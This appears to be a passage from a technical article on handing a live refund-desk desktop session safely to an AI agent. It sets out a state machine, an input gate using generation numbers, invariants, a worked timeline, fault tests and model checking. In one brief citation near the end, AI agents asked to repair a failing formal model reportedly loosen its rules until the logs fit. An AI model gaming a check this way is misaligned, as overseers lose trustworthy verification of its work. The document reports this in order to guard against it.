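The session starts as *owned* by its old controller. When someone withdraws that ownership, the session becomes *revoking*. Nobody owns it, and the gate refuses input from all programs while the harness clears up the input the old controller left. Once that input can no longer change anything, the session becomes *quiescent*. The agent then becomes the owner and is *observing*, then *ready* to take a particular step, then *acting* until it has that step's result. If evidence is missing at any point, the session becomes *blocked*, and only a person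 can unblock it.

The time limits in the table are guesses that suit a refund desk.

| Change of state | What must already hold | Evidence required | Time limit | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned to revoking | Someone entitled to withdraw ownership has done so | The authority has saved a higher generation number and the gate has confirmed it | 1 second | Block, and disconnect the old controller by hand |
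| Revoking to quiescent | The gate refuses the old number | The old processes have exited, a marker has come through the queue, all keys and buttons are up, and every submitted action has a result or an "unknown" entry | 10 seconds | Block, and name what is missing |
| Quiescent to observing | The new owner isn't holding down a key or button | The authority and the gate both record the agent as the owner | 1 second | Block |
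| Observing to ready | The task still has a step to take | The order, amount and refund history, all read since the agent became the owner, and an approval if the step sends money | 5 seconds for each reading, none for the approval | Read again up to three times, then block |
| Ready to acting | The generation number has not changed | A last reading that matches the values the step depends on | 10 seconds | Return to observing |
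| Acting to observing | The gate has passed on the action | A result from the application or the server | 30 seconds | List the outcome as unknown and block that order |
| Blocked to revoking | A person has dealt with the missing evidence | A deliberate instruction to continue | None | Stay blocked |

The clerk can interrupt in any state and gets the session at once, without waiting for quiescence. The harness should show the clerk any action still in flight, since the clerk might otherwise repeat it. When the clerk hands the session back, the handover goes through revoking like any other takeover.

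### The gate and the resume step

In this pseudocode, an input can be a single key press or a longer action that the harness sends in one uninterrupted call. The gate keeps a numbered log, and `last_change` is the number of the latest entry that records a change of owner or a delivered input.

```
gate(input):                              # runs as one uninterruptible step
    if input comes from the clerk's keyboard or mouse:
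        if owner is not clerk:
            change_owner(clerk)           # saves generation + 1
            log("interrupted")
            return                        # discards the clerk's first key
        log(input); deliver(input); return

    if owner is none:                     refuse("no owner")
    if input.generation != generation:    refuse("old generation")

    if owner is agent:
        if state is not READY:            refuse("not ready")
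        if input.seen_at < last_change:   refuse("old observation")
        if read(input.fields) != input.expected:
            state = OBSERVING
            refuse("form changed")
        state = ACTING

    log(input)                            # before delivery, in case of a crash
    deliver(input)
```

Each refusal is logged and ends the step. Other input waits while the gate rereads the form, so the script's 8 can't arrive between that reading and the click through any route the gate covers.

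When ownership changes, the gate releases any keys the old owner left down, much as a Wayland compositor does when it pauses an emulated keyboard. The old owner therefore never needs permission to send a final release. Mouse buttons are an exception. Releasing one can complete a click on a control such as "Issue refund", so the gate should leave the mouse button down and block.

```
resume(task):                             # runs only while OBSERVING
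    g     = generation
    start = number of the latest log entry
    facts = read(order, amount, reason, refund history)
    if a fact is missing:                 block("cannot read the form")

    step = first step of task that facts show is still needed
    if there is none:                     finish
    if step depends on an unknown outcome:

block("earlier attempt unresolved")
    if step sends money:                  get approval for (step, facts, g)

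    if generation is still g:             state = READY
    else:                                 stop
    return step marked with g, start and facts
```

The gate repeats the checks on the generation and the form because either can change after `resume` finishes.

### Five invariants

An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the machine can reach. Suppose the gate delivers an input x as log entry p. Let G(p) be the generation number at p, g(x) the generation number that x carries, s(x) the latest log entry when the harness began the observation that x is based on, and c(p) the latest log entry before p that records a change of owner or a delivered input.

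1. No input passes the gate with an old number: g(x) = G(p). The gate gives the clerk's own keystrokes the current number.
2. No action by the agent rests on an observation from before the latest takeover, interruption or delivered input: s(x) ≥ c(p).
3. The session has at most one owner, and none while it is revoking.
4. The generation number never falls, even when the authority or the gate restarts.
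5. The agent sends no money for an order while the outcome of an earlier attempt on that order is unknown.

The second invariant compares log positions instead of times, so it still holds if two computers' clocks disagree. It also requires the agent to look again after each of its own actions. This rules out long batches of actions, which save many exchanges with the model, unless the harness sends the batch as one uninterrupted call or a program reads the form between actions.

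All five statements concern the gate, the authority and the harness. None of them guarantees that the model chose the right order.

### The refund, from start to finish

Suppose the script runs on another computer and types through a remote-desktop connection. The gate runs on the office computer and treats everything from that connection as generation 33. The script typed a 4 and then an 8. It got no response, so it sent the 8 again. The first 8 has just passed the gate, and the second is stuck in the remote-desktop software. The times are illustrative and start from the moment the manager assigns the agent.

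| Time (seconds) | What happens | Generation | State afterwards | Amount field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | The gate passes on the script's first 8, but the browser is busy. | 33 | Owned by the script | 4 |
| 0.0 | The manager assigns the agent. The authority saves 34, and the gate begins refusing 33. | 34 | Revoking | 4 |
| 0.2 | The authority stops the script and confirms that its process has exited. | 34 | Revoking | 4 |
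| 0.3 | The gate sends a press of Shift as a marker. | 34 | Revoking | 4 |
| 0.9 | The browser handles the 8 and then the marker. | 34 | Revoking | 48 |
| 1.0 | All keys are up, and the log contains no submission. | 34 | Quiescent | 48 |
| 1.1 | The authority makes the agent the owner. | 34 | Observing | 48 |
| 1.6 | The harness reads order 7315, 48, an empty reason field and "No refunds for this order". | 34 | Observing | 48 |
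| 5.0 | The agent enters "damaged" as the reason. | 34 | Acting | 48 |
| 7.0 | The connection recovers, and the second 8 arrives. The gate refuses it. | 34 | Observing | 48 |
| 7.4 | The harness reads the form and the refund history again. | 34 | Observing | 48 |
| 10.5 | The manager approves a $48 refund from another screen. | 34 | Ready | 48 |
| 10.6 | The clerk presses 5 in the amount field. The gate discards the key and makes the clerk the owner. | 35 | Owned by the clerk | 48 |
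| 10.7 | The agent's click on "Issue refund" arrives, marked 34. The gate refuses it. | 35 | Owned by the clerk | 48 |
| 52.0 | The clerk has changed the reason to "damaged in transit" and selects "Continue". | 36 | Revoking | 48 |
| 52.5 | A new marker comes through, all keys are up, and the agent becomes the owner. | 36 | Observing | 48 |
| 53.0 | The harness reads everything again. | 36 | Observing | 48 |
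| 57.5 | The manager approves the refund again. | 36 | Ready | 48 |
| 58.0 | The last reading matches, and the gate passes on the click. | 36 | Acting | 48 |
| 59.3 | The page shows a confirmation number, and the order's record shows one $48 refund. | 36 | Observing | – |

The revocation did not stop the first 8, but an agent that looked at 0.2 seconds would have seen only a 4. The gate's log showed a recently delivered keystroke and no sign that the browser had handled it, so the harness waited for the marker before looking. Without the gate, the second 8 would have changed 48 to 488 while the agent was working on the reason.

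The agent's first click was for the right amount and had the manager's approval. The gate was still right to block it, because nobody yet knew why the clerk had touched the form. Blocking it led to a second approval and added about 47 seconds, most of which the clerk spent typing.

Even the successful run relies on the shop's server to reject a second refund if someone has just issued one from another computer.

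### Injecting faults

The takeover procedure is meant to handle late keystrokes and crashes, so a run without these faults barely tests it. Testers have to cause them deliberately, using a test copy of the shop that sends no real money.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result | Log entries that prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late input | Hold the script's 8 in the remote-desktop software and release it at different moments after revocation | The gate refuses the 8 | "Old generation: 33, current 34", followed by a reading of 48 |
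| Owner crashes | Kill the agent's harness just before the click, just after it, and after the server has issued the refund | The new owner finishes the first case, and checks the outcome of the other two without clicking again | A logged click with no result, "outcome unknown", and one refund in the shop's records |
| Shift left down | Kill the script between pressing and releasing Shift | The gate releases Shift before the agent gets the session | "Released Shift" and "all keys up", both before "quiescent" |
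| Focus changes | Move the focus to the reason field after the agent has planned to type in the amount field | The gate refuses the typing, and the agent looks again | "Form changed: focus", with no delivered input after it |
| Lost reply | Let the server issue the refund, then drop its reply | The agent does not click again | One delivered click, "outcome unknown", and one refund in the shop's records |
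| Clerk types during resumption | Press a key at random moments between the handback and the click | The clerk becomes the owner, and the gate refuses whatever the agent had planned | "Interrupted", a higher generation number, and refusals of the old one |

For the focus test, the gate has to include the focus among the values it rereads. Whether the test passes can also depend on timing. *Metis* (2026) describes agent software that checks which application is in front before it allows typing, but reuses each answer for 250 milliseconds. This software would pass a test that moved the focus 1,000 milliseconds after the check, but could fail one that moved it after 100 milliseconds.

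The shop's records have to be separate from the agent's log, because a log can't show an effect that its own software missed. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Song Xu, 2026) used separate records to test an agent's tool calls under ten kinds of fault. When replies were lost or delayed, each of three simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. A version that ignored repeated requests without checking the target afterward also avoided duplicates, but it left the outcome unclear in all 100 Linux trials. The lost-reply test should therefore count refunds and also check that somebody eventually learns what happened to the refund.

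In the other 34 trials, the simpler versions avoided duplicates only because the action changed a case from one state to another, and the target rejected the same change the second time. Similarly, if the test copy of the shop refuses a second refund on the same order, a careless agent will pass the lost-reply test, so testers should turn that protection off.

Testers also need proof that each fault occurred. Song Xu had to treat 500 trials on each of two platforms as inconclusive because no record confirmed that the reply had been lost or delayed, and then ran separate trials with such records. If a test only checks that the amount is still 48, a late 8 that never arrived looks the same as one that was successfully refused.

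*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the log should also record what the model had seen before it acted. In one test, an airline's booking system reported a successful change that it had not made. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterward in 27, and never saw it in 57. The total of 101 combines agents that ignored the evidence with agents that never looked for it, and the two failures need different fixes.

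Whether a model looks can also depend on small details of the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking again, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. This is a good reason for the harness to read the refund form automatically every time.

To diagnose timing faults, the log should record four times for each action: when the form changed, when the new reading became available, when the action became final, and when the application received it. Chen and Wang compared two failed runs in which an agent tried to click a disappearing notification. Both took 400 milliseconds from observation to action, so the total delay alone could not distinguish them. In one, the notification vanished after the click was final, so faster delivery might have helped. In the other, it vanished before the click was final, but the agent's latest picture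 still showed it.

### Checking every order of events

Fault tests cover only the sequences that someone thought of. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a state machine, tries every order of events within set limits, and prints the steps that led to any invariant failure.

In *PaxosLease Revisited*, Trencséni (2026) applied such a checker to a protocol he had published with two colleagues in 2012. In the protocol, which two open-source databases had used, a group of computers grants a lease to one owner. The checker found sequences in which two computers owned the lease at once. In one of them, a delayed request restored a lease that its owner had already released, overwriting the next owner's lease. The delayed release then cleared the restored lease, and a third request succeeded while the second owner was still active. This sequence had 40 states, and a tester would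 be unlikely to write it by hand.

A model checker could handle the refund desk's machine easily. The model needs to include the script, the clerk, the agent, a few delayed keystrokes, a few generation numbers, and crashes that can happen at any step. It can represent the form with just a record of whose input last changed it.

A clean result could also mean that the model is too simple to fail. Trencséni guarded against this by weakening one rule at a time, and all five weakened versions produced two owners. At the refund desk, one such version would have the gate get the new generation number from the agent's first action instead of from the authority. If the checker doesn't then find the script's 8 getting through after the number changes but before the agent acts, the model is missing something.

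Checking of this kind now takes little time and effort. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a set of rules for coordinating several agents on each of 48 tasks. The checker accepted 30 of the sets at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs, and each check took less than a minute.

Such a check does not cover four things. The first is any case beyond the limits set for the search. Trencséni's completed searches covered more than five billion distinct states, but with at most two computers competing for the lease and three granting it. A fault that occurs only with three or more competitors could have gone undetected.

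The finished program may also differ from the model. One of the databases' bugs was a subtraction that could wrap around to a huge number, so that a computer started using a lease that had already expired. An abstract model would normally leave out such arithmetic. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a partial remedy called trace validation, which tests whether the events logged by a real program are possible in the model. The gate's log could supply those events. But *Specula* (2026) reports that AI agents asked to repair a failing model tend to loosen its rules until the logged events fit, so someone has to check the invariants again after each repair.

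Participants may not follow the checked rules either. Xia and colleagues put the rules in agents' prompts and used software to reject messages and locks that the design didn't include. On 15 tasks, rules that had passed the check reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1 to 14.1 percent. Some runs still got stuck because nothing forced the agents to take the steps in order. Telling the agent to look again after an interruption would be similarly weak, so the gate has to reject old observations.

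Finally, the five invariants don't require progress, so a session that blocks at the first step and stays there satisfies all of them. The check should also confirm that every takeover ends in ready, finished or blocked, and that a person gets a message if it blocks. Even then, the check can't establish that the agent read 48 correctly or that the customer was owed the money.

### Benchmarks of takeover

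Several benchmarks published in 2026 cover part of takeover, but none appears to test a change of owner, leftover input and a fresh look at a live session together.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in name to a test of the whole takeover procedure. In 386 of its 1,039 tasks, the receiving model inherits work in a simulated order service. For example, an earlier agent may already have changed an address, and the receiver loses points for changing it again. Across all 739 tasks that tested continuing inherited work, GPT-5.4 did best of six models but met every requirement on only 57.9 percent, even with the full history. The benchmark measures whether a model understands what its predecessor did, but it includes no cases where something the predecessor sent arrives late.

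*Handoff Debt* (2026) reports 2,172 runs in which a coding agent took over an interrupted task, but it freezes the code at the handoff. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and *DeskCraft* (2026), the user intervenes by sending the agent a message, not by taking control. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studies people who do take control and measures how often they give it back, but not whether the change of control was safe.

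*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions at the refund desk. It runs desktop tasks from OSWorld with a simulated user that opens windows, takes notes and moves the focus while the agent works. With eight attempts at each of 300 tasks, one small model solved 22.7 percent without the simulated user and 20.3 percent with it. But the simulated user never types or clicks in a window it did not open, so it can't send an 8 to the refund form. Dropping that rule and adding a previous controller whose input is still on its way would make this a test of takeover.

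### Systems without an input gate

On a plain shared desktop, nothing checks generation numbers, so the first invariant doesn't hold. The agent can make stray keystrokes less likely and can often notice them afterward, but it can't block them.

The shop can still follow most of the procedure. Someone stops the script and closes its remote connection so nothing more can arrive from outside. The agent asks the clerk to leave the form alone and waits for an answer. It sends a marker, reads the form, and fills in what is missing through the accessibility interface or in a single uninterrupted call. It then leaves clicking "Issue refund" to the clerk, who can check the amount at that moment. When money is involved, this seems the best substitute for a gate, though it gives up some of the benefit of having an agent.

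If the agent has to click itself, it should read the amount just before clicking and check it against the confirmation just after. The check after the click can't prevent a mistaken $488 refund, but it lets someone call the payment provider within seconds instead of finding the error in the monthly accounts.

A program that watches the screen also helps. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, an agent playing a color-matching game chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The program discarded the click, which would have hit orange. Like the screenshot comparisons, though, such a program could miss one extra digit in a small field.

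Another option is to copy the session instead of sharing it. *TClone* (2026) describes software that duplicates a running desktop, giving each copy its own pointer, clipboard and input stream. The agent's copy would start with the half-completed form, and a late 8 would go to the original. The desktop must already be running inside TClone's containers, which rules out an ordinary office computer. The original and the copy can both submit the form, so the shop must close the original before the agent clicks.

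### The cost in delay

In the example, the first takeover took 1.1 seconds before the agent could look at the form, and the second took half a second. The model's thinking took longer than either takeover. Keeping careful records adds little time at this scale. Song Xu's full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one, but it still handled 42 actions per second on Linux.

In Chen and Wang's tests, making the model plan again after a change added as much as 6.1 seconds, whereas correcting the position of a planned click took about a millisecond. When the target was a slowly moving balloon, the agent hit it every time if it kept its original plan and missed every time if it started over, because the balloon had moved again. A refund form that keeps changing could also keep making the agent's new plans out of date, so the table allows three more readings before the session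 blocks.

The longest delays come from missing evidence. A lost reply can mean waiting a minute and a half for the shop's records to become reliable, or waiting until the next morning to reach someone at the payment provider.
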